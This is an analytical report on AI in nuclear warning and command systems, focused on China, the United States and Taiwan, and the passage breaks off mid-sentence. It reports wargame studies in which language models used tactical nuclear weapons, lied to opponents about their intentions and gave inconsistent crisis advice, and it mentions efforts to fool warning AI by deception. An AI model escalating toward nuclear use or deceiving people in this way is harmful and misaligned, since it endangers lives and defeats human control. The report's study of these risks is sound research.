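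The 2022 report omits the scenarios and the reasoning that led from each one to its trends, so readers can't tell whether a trend is necessary for a scenario or might only make war slightly more likely. For example, the list includes China's share of influential AI research papers, which can hardly be a condition for nuclear war. The reasoning may also have been unfinished. Five months later, Wehsener and colleagues wrote that existing research had not established how escalatory an attack on NC3 would be or what the pathways to escalation would look like.

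The Institute for Security and Technology was more explicit at its 2025 workshop, which used four imagined worlds. For a given world, participants had to name the 8 to 10 most important decisions or events that would need to happen by 2030, and look for feedback loops that could make that world more likely or more dangerous. Asking about feedback loops is useful because a list of events doesn't show how one event makes another more likely.

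The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) urged participants in its one-day workshop not to "fight the scenario." This keeps the meeting moving, but it discourages people from answering that no believable series of events leads to the scenario. IST's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) gives three lessons from the workshop, about human control, the need for wargames and the weakness of verification, but does not include the participants' lists.

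### A false warning over Taiwan

Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* shows this step explicitly by placing a short story next to a fault tree. In the story, low oil and gas prices leave Russia unable to maintain its warning system. The only satellite in position detects flares near American missile fields, and then a piece of space debris knocks it out. The tree includes neither the oil price nor the debris. It has just one box for a false signal and another for the failure to resolve it in time, which a software crash could also have caused.

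Forecasters can apply the same process to an invented scenario for Taiwan. In 2029, China blockades the island and an American carrier group sails toward it. A Chinese AI system that combines satellite and radar data falsely reports that missiles are heading for China's silos. Beijing calls Washington and gets no answer. Chinese officers can't disprove the report in the few minutes they have, and China's leaders order a nuclear launch against the United States.

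To find the conditions, an analyst removes one detail at a time and asks whether the scenario could still happen. It could happen without the carrier group, since American bombers on Guam might frighten Beijing just as much, and it could happen even if Washington answered the phone, since Chinese leaders might not believe a denial. The unanswered call is only one way for a false alarm to go uncorrected, so the condition is that nobody disproves the alarm in time. Similarly, the scenario requires a military crisis, but not necessarily a blockade.

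Other details have to stay. China must be able to launch before the missiles are due to land. Otherwise, the deadline would pass without any explosions and everyone would know that the alarm was false. AI also has to stay, because the purpose of this scenario is to study it. A war could start this way without AI, since computers without it have raised false alarms too, but that would be a different scenario.

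Six conditions remain. The probabilities below are invented and cover the period to the end of 2030.

| Condition | Estimated with calm times in mind | Estimated for a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| A military crisis over Taiwan occurs | 20% | 20% |
| China relies on AI to interpret warnings | 30% | 40% |
| China is able and prepared to launch on warning | 50% | 80% |
| The AI reports an attack that isn't happening | 5% | 20% |
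| Nobody disproves the report in time | 20% | 50% |
| China's leaders order a nuclear launch | 10% | 30% |
| **All six** | **0.003%** | **0.19%** |

An analyst who estimates each condition separately, thinking of calm years, gets about 1 chance in 33,000. That is the wrong calculation, because all of the later steps take place during a crisis. The probabilities to multiply are conditional ones:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

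A crisis could make each of the later conditions more likely. Commanders might switch on an AI system they had planned to test for another year. Forces would be on higher alert, and the AI would have more aircraft and missiles to misread. The Americans might be jamming Chinese communications, and leaders who already expected an attack would be more likely to believe a warning. With the crisis estimates, the chance rises 64-fold, to about 1 in 520, because the six probabilities are multiplied together, though none of them rises more than fourfold.

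Multiplying the error rates of radars and satellites can understate the risk of a false warning of attack. Suppose each reports a false attack on one night in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same night only once in a million nights. But a fault elsewhere in the warning system can produce a false warning without an error in either. Barrett recounts that in 1980 a faulty computer chip at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defense command, indicated an attack that no satellite or radar had detected.

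IST's groups of trends mostly concern the first three rows of the table. None covers the last three, which are the machine's mistake, the failure to catch it and the decision to launch. These reduce the probability more than the first three do. In the tabletop exercise that Wehsener and colleagues ran for their 2023 study, players had more confidence in human advisers than in AI ones. If Chinese leaders under attack felt the same way about an AI's warning, the last two probabilities should be lower. But the players knew that no missiles were coming, and real leaders might react differently.

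Halving any of the six probabilities halves the result, so governments can't use the multiplication alone to decide which condition to work on. They also have to consider which one they can change, what they would have to give up to change it, and whether the change would make another condition more likely. For example, removing AI from China's warning system would make this scenario impossible, but if the AI had been catching errors made by older equipment, that equipment would cause more false alarms.

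### The odds of a scenario and the odds of war

A scenario can't be more probable than its least probable condition. If there is a 20% chance of a military crisis over Taiwan by 2030, every scenario that requires one has at most a 20% chance, however convincing the rest of the story is. An analyst who is confident that one condition won't hold can therefore set the scenario aside without studying the others. But the limit is the probability that the condition holds, which may be higher than the probability that the public finds out about it. A military could, for example, put AI into its warning system and keep it secret for years.

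Nuclear war as a whole can be more probable than any condition of a single scenario, because there are other routes to it. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 14 interrelated routes. If 14 routes each had a probability of 0.19% and no two could happen together, the total would be 2.7%. In the fault tree for the United States and Russia, about half of the risk came from false alarms in calm periods, which an analyst working backward from a crisis would have missed.

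People also misjudge single scenarios, most famously through the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it with professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high on average, even though relations are suspended in every case where both events happen. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by giving people a reason for it, and scenario authors provide such reasons at every step.

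Listing the conditions and multiplying their probabilities helps prevent this error but can lead to the opposite one. In August 2015, the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him roughly even odds at each stage and multiplied them to get about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but the reasoning was flawed. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his odds at the fifth should be a good deal better than even.

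An analyst can make almost any war look very unlikely by dividing the path to it into enough stages. For example, the last row of the Taiwan table gives a 30% chance that China's leaders order a launch. Someone could split this into three stages, in which a general recommends the launch, the leaders agree and their staff pass on the order. At 50% each, the chance falls to 12.5% without any new evidence about China.

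### Reasoning forward from the present

Other analysts start from the present and ask where it could lead. In *Lighting the Path Ahead*, Krepinevich first assumes that China will join the United States and Russia as a nuclear power of the first rank and that the US government's finances will get much worse. Krepinevich then adds other "drivers", developments likely and important enough that planners can't ignore them, and works forward from them to crises set between 2035 and 2045.

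One of these crises begins in February 2041 between India and Pakistan. Pakistan and then India mobilize their nuclear forces, and the United States, China and Russia race to bring theirs to full readiness. An analyst who worked backward from a war over Taiwan would probably never have thought of South Asia. In another scenario, set in 2039, China tries to seize Taiwan and uses several dozen nuclear weapons that have very low yields or are designed for electromagnetic effects. Because China uses them deliberately, this route to nuclear use requires no false alarm or misunderstanding.

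The weakness of this approach is that all the scenarios share the same starting assumptions. If China stops building warheads well short of the American total, they all become less useful. Krepinevich also thinks senior officials have time for only three to six scenarios. A set that small, built from reasonably likely developments, is unlikely to include a chain of improbable events like the false warning over Taiwan.

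Amy Nelson and Alexander Montgomery criticized vivid stories about AI disasters. Nelson has since helped run a study at the think tank New America, *Future-Proofing U.S. Nuclear Policy* (Nelson and Kvaratskhelia, 2026), which examines what would happen if the United States deployed a new nuclear-armed cruise missile at sea in the mid-2030s. Nelson and Kvaratskhelia interviewed 18 nuclear experts and concluded that the experts disagreed more about how future crises would unfold than about the missile's technical features.

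Nelson and Kvaratskhelia then built four futures from two uncertainties: whether technology changes steadily or disruptively, and whether other countries see America's nuclear forces as defensive or offensive. In the calmest future, where technology changes steadily and other countries see the forces as defensive, participants considered the missile largely redundant. The researchers also collected probabilities from experts, as IST had done, but used them as early signs of which future was approaching.

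In one part of the interviews, the researchers worked backward by asking experts to imagine a plausible future in which the missile had the opposite effect from the one they expected. The missile's firmest supporters generally thought such a future was very unlikely or would require an implausible upheaval in world politics. Skeptics and undecided experts were more willing to consider that they might be wrong. The supporters may be right, but the exercise is a simple way to find out whose confidence depends on never having considered the alternative.

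Working backward makes it easier to find disasters that require several unlikely things to happen together, which analysts tend to miss when they reason forward. But analysts who work backward tend to overlook cases where the same conditions are present and no war follows. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995 had much in common with the opening of a worst-case scenario, and both ended peacefully. An analyst who studies only scenarios that end in war will find a crisis in nearly all of them and may conclude that crises usually lead to war. In the Taiwan example, every version of the scenario requires a crisis, yet even with the higher estimates, about 99 out of 100 such crises would end without this war.

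## AI in nuclear warning, command and crisis advice

The false-warning scenario over Taiwan requires that the Chinese military, or the American military if the roles are reversed, relies on AI to interpret warnings and can launch before the reported missiles are due to land. Neither government publishes enough to show whether it uses AI this way. Most claims about this come from officials' speeches, contracts or analysts' guesses, which vary widely in reliability.

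### What the United States has disclosed

US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, has said it wants to use AI. Gen. Anthony Cotton, its commander at the time, told a conference in October 2024 that AI would improve decisions but must never make them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. In March 2025, he told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions and saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" it in nuclear systems. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) quotes this testimony, which suggests that adoption was still incomplete. Cotton's successor, Adm. Richard Correll, has listed AI among the technologies reshaping the threats the command faces, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*.

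Outside experts describe modest use so far. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, a 2026 War on the Rocks interview, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that nuclear AI is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though work continues on uses such as protecting nuclear command networks from hackers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarizes a discussion among more than 60 specialists in Washington in February 2026, treats it as settled that AI is already in parts of NC3 but does not identify them. It also lists eight ways AI could be used in nuclear forces, including early warning. SIPRI (2024) adds that technical and logistical obstacles could slow adoption. American early warning is already "semi-automated", as Agahi (2026) puts it in *Before the Warning Becomes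 a Crisis*, but that need not involve machine learning, since a computer can track a missile by fixed rules.

The US government's main safeguard is a promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. Taken literally, "informing" requires a person between the sensors and the president, as well as between the president and the missiles. But an officer who merely passes on what a machine reports would arguably meet that requirement. Air Force and Space Force officials have used a looser phrase, that humans must be in or at least "on" the loop, according to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*. In military usage, a machine with a human in the loop waits for approval, while one with a human on the loop acts unless someone stops it. The same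 officials ruled out letting a machine alone decide to use nuclear weapons.

This promise is policy, so a president can drop it. Saalman notes that the Trump administration published no posture review in 2025 and had not explicitly withdrawn the 2022 wording, which Cotton repeated during Trump's second term. In 2023, members of both houses of Congress introduced bills to ban federal spending on a nuclear launch by an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control, but neither became law. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 contains a weaker policy statement, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. On June 5, 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable, and to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, according to a Washington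 Examiner opinion piece, *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026).

Budgets and program documents contain more information about AI for warheads than for nuclear warning. The agency that maintains American warheads published a strategy in 2024 for using AI to design, manufacture and inspect them. In December 2024, the Pentagon announced four generative AI pilot projects covering 15 uses, including command and control, but they are for the military in general rather than nuclear forces specifically. The government expects to spend nearly $1 trillion on its nuclear forces over a decade. NC3 is a major part of modernizing those forces, but the total doesn't show how much will go to AI.

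The most alarming claim, made in The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, is that AI is entering "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict an enemy's launch and disable the weapons beforehand. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from government documents, contract records and commanders' remarks. If the claim is right, AI could cause a false alarm earlier than in the Taiwan scenario. A prediction that China is about to launch would also be harder to disprove than a report that it has launched, because a reported launch can be checked by whether a missile appears on radar or lands when expected.

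### What is known about China

China's official statements are vaguer. In its arms control white paper of November 2025, the government says that humans must control all "relevant weapons systems", without specifically mentioning nuclear ones. A year earlier, Xi Jinping had agreed with Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Saalman reads the white paper as a return to broader language. The change may mean little, since the white paper does not withdraw the 2024 statement.

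Saalman's evidence from contracts and research is mostly old and only loosely related to nuclear weapons. In November 2020, the Chinese military's space and cyber branch reportedly hired EverSec to build an AI platform for early warning of cyberattacks. CASIC, a state-owned missile maker, began work in 2015 on deep learning that recognizes targets and combines data from several radars. The Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on AI that predicts the paths of hypersonic gliders. All of this would be useful in a missile warning system, but it doesn't show that China has put AI into one. Saalman's own judgments about AI in Chinese bombers and missiles are appropriately tentative.

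There is better evidence that China is preparing to launch on warning. The white paper calls for capabilities in "strategic early warning" and "rapid response". In its December 2025 report on China's military, the Pentagon described the posture as "early warning counterstrike" and reported that Chinese infrared satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds and alert a command center within three or four minutes. A 2024 study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research center, concluded that nuclear orders would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, skipping the joint commands. These capabilities don't show what China's leaders would do with them, since even with a perfect warning system the leaders could wait for the first explosions before retaliating.

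For the Taiwan scenario, China is close to being able to launch on warning, but whether it would rely on AI to interpret the warnings remains a guess. It has a motive to use AI this way and has done research on it. It would also have good reason to hide any such use, so the 2022 forecast question about neural networks in NC3 may be hard to resolve.

### How an error would travel from sensor to decision

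An AI error in a warning system could become more convincing as it is passed up to a country's leaders. In a hypothetical example, a Chinese satellite detects a hot plume over the Pacific. A classifier, the program that labels each event, gives it a score of 70% for a missile launch. A second program combines this score with radar data and, because of the score, labels some faint echoes as missiles too. A language model's summary for the duty officers describes an attack detected by two kinds of sensor, and a planning tool prepares options for retaliation. When the report reaches China's leaders, neither they nor their advisers know that it began with a single score of 70%.

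Even that score would mislead people who read it as a 70% chance of attack, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose a warning system has to judge 100 suspicious events a year, such as rocket tests and burning gas wells, and a real attack comes once in 1,000 years. One event in 100,000 is then an attack. Suppose also that the classifier recognizes 99% of attacks and mistakes only one harmless event in 1,000 for an attack. The chance that an alarm is real is

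P(attack|alarm) = P(alarm|attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm) = 0.99 × 0.00001 / 0.00101

or about 1%. Over 1,000 years, the system would raise about 100 false alarms and one true one. Recognizing every attack instead of 99% of them would barely change this. The rate of false alarms and the rarity of attacks matter far more.

| Invented case | Harmless events that cause an alarm | Events that are attacks | Chance that an alarm is real |
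|---|---|---|---|
| Calm period | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| Calm period, better classifier | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| Crisis that confuses the classifier | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |

Leaders have good reason to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, when an attack is more likely. But a crisis also produces air and sea activity that the classifier has rarely seen. If this raises its false-alarm rate tenfold, an alarm that leaders think is equally likely to be true or false is actually ten times as likely to be false as true. Leaders wouldn't know the classifier's actual error rate, so they couldn't tell which row of the table applied.

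A second sensor helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first's. If a radar with the same error rates as the satellite also reports an attack in a calm period, the chance that the attack is real rises from 1% to 91%. But if one in ten of the satellite's false alarms has a cause that also triggers a false alarm from the radar, the chance rises only to 9%. An AI program that interprets data from both sensors could cause such shared errors.

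Nobody can measure these error rates well. Establishing with about 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 harmless events without a false alarm, or 30 years at 100 events a year. The detection rate is even harder to establish because no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack. Test launches show what a missile looks like in flight, but a mass attack exists only in simulations, and a classifier trained on them will reflect their designers' assumptions about what an attack looks like.

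An adversary may also try to fool the system. Washington and Beijing both want to hide their forces, though neither would normally want to cause a false alarm. Saalman describes suggestions in a 2018 Tsinghua University report for protecting China's retaliatory forces by attacking an enemy's sensors, using AI to mislead its AI, or other deception. A trick meant to hide missile launchers could also affect a warning system that uses the same data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that such exploits can spread unnoticed inside large models because people can't see how the models work. A third party might want to cause a false alarm. In *Foreign Affairs*, Erin Dumbacher raises the possibility that a deepfake could convince a leader that an enemy is about to strike first.

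All of this has to be sorted out within about half an hour, the time an intercontinental missile takes to fly between China and the United States, and sensors, officers and leaders each use up part of that time. SIPRI (2025) adds that AI in conventional forces can also shorten the time for decisions, even if a country keeps AI out of its nuclear systems. Faster drones and targeting leave leaders less time to work out what a rival is doing before something else happens. At the February 2026 meeting in Washington, one panelist defended slowness because it gives diplomats and others time to talk.

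### Whether people believe the machine

A false alarm leads to a launch only if people act on it. Many researchers worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. SIPRI warns that a recommendation from an opaque system can bias a decision-maker toward acting. But players in IST's 2023 tabletop exercise tended to favor human advisers over AI.

An officer may distrust an AI program in general and still follow it with four minutes left to decide and no other information. Distrust protects against an AI that reports an attack by mistake, but it does harm if older equipment raises a false alarm and nobody believes the AI when it correctly identifies the alarm as false.

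A larger experiment suggests that people may pay too little attention to how good a system is. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 people with backgrounds in academia, intelligence, the military or government play advisers to the US president, in 48 teams. In the fictional crisis, set in 2026, a crowd of small Chinese militia boats confronts an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait, and the teams have to recommend rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was very accurate and others that it was not, and they varied how well its crew was trained. Neither made a statistically significant difference to what the teams recommended. With only 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but accuracy and training should ideally have a large effect on such recommendations.

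In the second half of the game, the weapon misfires and kills Chinese militia members. China's response affected the teams' choices, so the players were paying attention to China. They may have treated the AI weapon like any other equipment.

### AI models as advisers and players

Lamparth and colleagues also ran the game with three language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each run, one model simulated a whole team's discussion and then chose from the same 21 actions. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, chose 16 of the actions about as often as the human teams did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. This count gives firing on Chinese boats the same weight as raising weapons production, so it doesn't establish that GPT-3.5 behaved most like the human teams overall. GPT-3.5 was the most confrontational of the three, and it fired on the boats more often when the researchers added the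 president's instructions, which included avoiding escalation.

The simulated discussions were poor, and the players agreed about nearly everything. Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. This is evidence against using such models to predict how a particular Chinese or American leader would act, though these models are now old and the game had no nuclear options.

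Payne's tournament of February 2026, in which 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use, tested newer models over many turns. On each turn, the two sides secretly and simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions and could lie. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war.

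The rules of the game probably explain much of this. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to how much further it had escalated, and a large enough lead won the game. Both sides lost forces, but the game ended in mutual destruction only if both chose all-out war on the same turn. The instructions for some models also included the line "this opportunity may not come again". A real president who used nuclear weapons against China would get no such automatic reward and would have to expect retaliation.

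Payne answers a related criticism, that the Cold War-like scenarios primed the models, by noting that three models with the same instructions behaved very differently. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but it doesn't show how often any of them would use nuclear weapons in a game that penalized their use.

A later study by the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 151 short scenarios. Half of the scenarios were about escalation, and in those the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the countries and wording and ran each prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. No model used nuclear weapons in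 more than 1.9% of its answers on escalation, and Claude never used them. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

The two results are closer than they look, because Payne counts games and Jensen and colleagues count single answers. Payne's games lasted 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn. If each of those 32 decisions had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, 46% of games would include nuclear use at least once, which is still only half of Payne's figure. The territory rule, the deadlines and opponents who kept escalating could explain the rest of the gap.

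The answers varied between runs, which is the most worrying finding for anyone considering a language model as a crisis adviser. All five runs matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who disliked the first answer could keep asking until the model recommended what they already wanted to do, then tell the president that the AI agreed.

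The answers also depended on the country the model was advising. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The difference may reflect how the countries' doctrines really differ. In a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its no-first-use policy.

The language a model reasons in may also affect its advice. Jensen and colleagues, summarizing Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), report that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. Payne tested models only in English, as did Jensen and colleagues, so their results may poorly predict how a system would advise Chinese officers in Chinese.

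Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and Lamparth and colleagues had human players but no nuclear options, so neither study can show whether the models are quicker to use nuclear weapons than experts would be. The experiments also have little bearing on early warning itself, because a program that identifies missile plumes would fail in different ways from a chatbot that plays president. They do show that a model's advice can change with the deadline, the wording or from one run to the next, which is reason enough to keep it out of a half-hour decision.

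### Whether AI could make false alarms less dangerous

There is also a serious case that AI would reduce the risk. Agahi writes that AI could improve how a warning system processes and verifies information and presents it to commanders. Some Chinese scholars agree. The Tsinghua report argues that when nuclear powers don't trust each other, better reconnaissance gives their leaders more credible information. Cotton, the former American commander, hoped that AI would give leaders more "decision space".

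In the invented example, a classifier with a tenth of the errors would raise a false alarm once a century instead of once a decade. This would greatly reduce the risk of escalation, though probably by less than a factor of ten. Officers who have seen several false alarms will doubt the next one, but those who have never seen one and know the system is excellent may believe it, even though ten out of eleven alarms would still be false. The risk depends on the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that leaders act on one, so the benefit would disappear if leaders became ten times as likely to act. That large an increase is unlikely, so the classifier would still be worth having.

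It is unclear whether anyone can build such a classifier. The shortage of data that makes AI's dangers hard to measure does the same for its benefits. To show that the false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000, the military would need about 30,000 harmless events without a false alarm, which is 300 years of events at the rate in the example. The military could test the classifier on old recordings, or run it for years alongside the existing system without letting it raise alarms. Both tests would be useful, but they would mostly show how the classifier performs in calm periods.

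The case that AI would give leaders more time to decide is stronger for the United States than for China. American forces can already launch on warning, so if AI cut the time for processing an alarm from five minutes to one, the president could have four more minutes to think. China is still building this ability. Faster processing might give its leaders more time too, but it might also make launching on warning practical for the first time. That would create a risk of launching on a false alarm, which a country doesn't face if it has to wait for the explosions.

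Similarly, the Tsinghua researchers who praise more accurate reconnaissance also fear that it will let the United States find China's mobile missiles, which would give China a reason to launch sooner.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends starting with lower-risk uses, such as maintaining equipment and finding security flaws in software. These uses are much easier to justify. For example, a program that predicts when a radio will fail makes hundreds of predictions a year, so its operators can soon learn how often it is wrong, and a mistake wastes only a spare part.

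## Nuclear forces, flashpoints, AI rivalry and diplomacy

Leaders who expect their weapons to survive an attack can wait when a warning looks doubtful. Whether China's leaders can wait depends on both countries' forces, and increasingly on which Chinese weapons they believe American AI can find.

### Warheads, missile tests and missile defense

China keeps the size of its arsenal secret, but outside estimates agree closely. SIPRI counted 620 Chinese warheads in January 2026, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 600, with more in production. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* compares the main figures for China and the United States, including estimates by the Federation of American Scientists.

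| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Latest official count | Low 600s through 2024 (from the Pentagon, not Beijing) | 3,748 in September 2023 |
| Latest independent estimates | 600 to 620 | About 3,700 |
| Warheads on missiles or ready at bomber bases | About 34 | About 1,800 |

The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China's stockpile grew by about 100 a year between 2020 and 2024, and at that rate it would reach about 1,100 by the end of 2030. But the Pentagon says production slowed in 2024, and SIPRI estimates that China added only about 20 warheads in 2025. At 20 a year, China would have about 720 by the end of 2030. In November 2026, Trump said that the Chinese would "catch us within 10 years", according to WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*. Catching up in that time would take about 300 new warheads a year.

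The low number of deployed warheads matters for the false-warning scenario because China can't launch a missile on warning while its warhead is in storage. *China defends nuclear policy amid scrutiny of arsenal expansion* (Mahmud, 2026) says SIPRI also reports that China has loaded hundreds of missiles into three silo fields. If SIPRI is right on both points, most of those missiles have no warheads in peacetime. China would have to take the warheads out of storage in a crisis, and American analysts might take this for preparations to attack. *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports that China may already be deploying more warheads. China would then not need to move those warheads in a crisis, but more of its missiles would be ready to launch on a false alarm.

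In July 2026, China carried out its third missile test in the Pacific, according to Perry World House (2026), a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The first was in the 1980s and the second in 2024. More frequent tests should make China's leaders more confident that their missiles work. The added tests also mean American sensors have more launches to classify correctly.

New START, the last legal limit on the American arsenal, expired on February 5, 2026. It had held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. China was never a party to it, but American worry about China's buildup was one of the obstacles to extending it. The United States can now put more warheads on its existing missiles, which is much faster than building new ones. It also wants more ways to use nuclear weapons on a small scale. In August 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's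 policy chief, called for "rationally employable, limited options" to manage escalation in a conventional war.

American missile defense probably worries Beijing more than the warhead count does. In January 2025, Trump announced a large expansion of air and missile defenses, now called Golden Dome, with planned interceptors in orbit. A defense that could stop 50 missiles would hardly matter against a full Russian attack, but it might stop most of what China had left after an American first strike.

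China is working on ways around such defenses. It has displayed the DF-5C, a missile with a range of more than 20,000 kilometers. Some observers think it could send a warhead partway around the Earth in orbit to avoid early warning systems, according to Adevărul's *Planurile nucleare ale Chinei pentru 2026*. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimates that China might have about 60 such missiles by 2035. They would make China's retaliation more certain but also give an American president less time to check whether an alarm is real.

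### Whether AI could make a disarming strike possible

To disarm China, the United States would have to destroy missiles in silos, on trucks and on submarines at almost the same time, then shoot down whatever China still managed to launch.

AI could help a great deal in targeting missile trucks, which survive by moving and hiding in tunnels, but it adds little against silos, which anyone with satellite pictures can find. To find the trucks, a program could search far more satellite images than people can, compare them with radar data and intercepted radio signals, and learn a missile brigade's habits, such as which roads it uses and when its fuel trucks leave. Combining ten clues might narrow a launcher's location from a province to a valley. At sea, a program could pick out a submarine's faint sounds from the noise of shipping, and cheap underwater drones could follow it out of port. AI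 might also help interceptors tell real warheads from decoys, and make interceptors cheaper to design and build.

These improvements would reinforce one another. Suppose China has 100 missiles that can reach the United States, and that each is destroyed or gets through independently of the others. The table shows the chance that none gets through, first without missile defense and then with a defense that stops 80% of the missiles China launches.

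| Chance of destroying each missile before launch | Average number left | None gets through, no defense | None gets through, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 13% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 82% |

A missile defense raises the chance that an attacker able to destroy 95% of the missiles would escape retaliation from almost zero to more than one in three. This is why China objects even to defenses that could never stop a full-scale attack. But even in the best case in the table, the attacker has an 18% chance of losing at least one city, which would deter almost any president who was not already convinced that war was coming. The failures to destroy missiles would also probably not be independent. If China found one way to fool the program searching for its missile trucks, dozens of missiles might survive together.

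Speed is another limit. Suppose an American satellite spots a truck, officers take 10 minutes to order a strike, and the missile flies for 30 minutes. At 45 kilometers an hour, the truck could be anywhere within 30 kilometers when the missile arrives. If a warhead destroys trucks within 3 kilometers, covering that circle takes about 100 warheads for a single truck. If AI eliminated the 10-minute delay, the number would fall to about 56. Also firing from a submarine close to China, with a flight time of 15 minutes, would lower it to about 14. Trucks that have to stay on roads would be easier to hit, but the attacker would still need to watch every truck continuously and redirect weapons in flight, which takes many more satellites or drones as well as better software.

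The sea is even harder to monitor because light and radio waves don't travel far in water. If an underwater drone could detect a submarine 5 kilometers away, watching the whole South China Sea would take about 45,000 drones. Waiting for submarines outside a port is far cheaper, so they are most exposed when they leave base. Most interceptors in orbit are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. If 2% are within reach of China's silos, the United States needs 50 in orbit for every missile China can launch at once, and China can offset those 50 by building one more missile.

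China can also use AI to hide its missile trucks. It could plan unpredictable routes for them, or build decoys that give off convincing heat and radio signals. A decoy truck costs much less than a missile, and an attacker has to tell decoys from real trucks almost every time.

Over the next five years, AI is therefore much more likely to help the United States find some of China's missiles than nearly all of them. A decisive breakthrough in AI could speed up software development and perhaps manufacturing, but the United States would still have to launch the satellites and put the drones in the water.

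### Why a believed threat can be enough

China's leaders have to act on what they think the United States can do. Suppose their planners believe that an American first strike would destroy 90% of 620 warheads, then read about American AI and raise their estimate to 97%. By Schelling's arithmetic, they would need more than 2,000 warheads for as many to survive, even if American forces had not changed.

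According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran. Washington would struggle to reassure Chinese officials even if it wanted to. To prove that its software can't find China's missiles, it would have to show them the software, and they would learn how to hide the missiles from it.

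Zhang (2026) argues from Chinese sources in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that the size of the arsenal has followed leaders' judgments about their main adversary since the 1960s. If so, the current growth is a reaction to the United States, and China will tend to build more warheads in response to each new American sensor or interceptor. But Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment thinks China already has a solid second-strike capability. If Zhao is right and Beijing agrees, fear for survival can't fully explain further growth. China may also want great-power status, or freedom to fight over Taiwan without facing American nuclear threats. American restraint would do less to slow a buildup with those aims.

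Mistaken confidence is also dangerous, because a president who wrongly believes AI has located nearly all of China's missiles may take risks over Taiwan that an accurate briefing would not justify.

### Attacking a rival's AI

Both governments describe AI as a contest that one side will win. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to seize the "commanding heights" of science and technology, as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* A government that took this literally might attack its rival's data centers to avoid losing permanently.

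The reasoning can be written as a comparison. Let p be the chance that the rival's AI project gives it a decisive advantage, s the chance that an attack prevents this, and r the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war. If L is the loss from being dominated and W the loss from nuclear war, an attack looks worthwhile when

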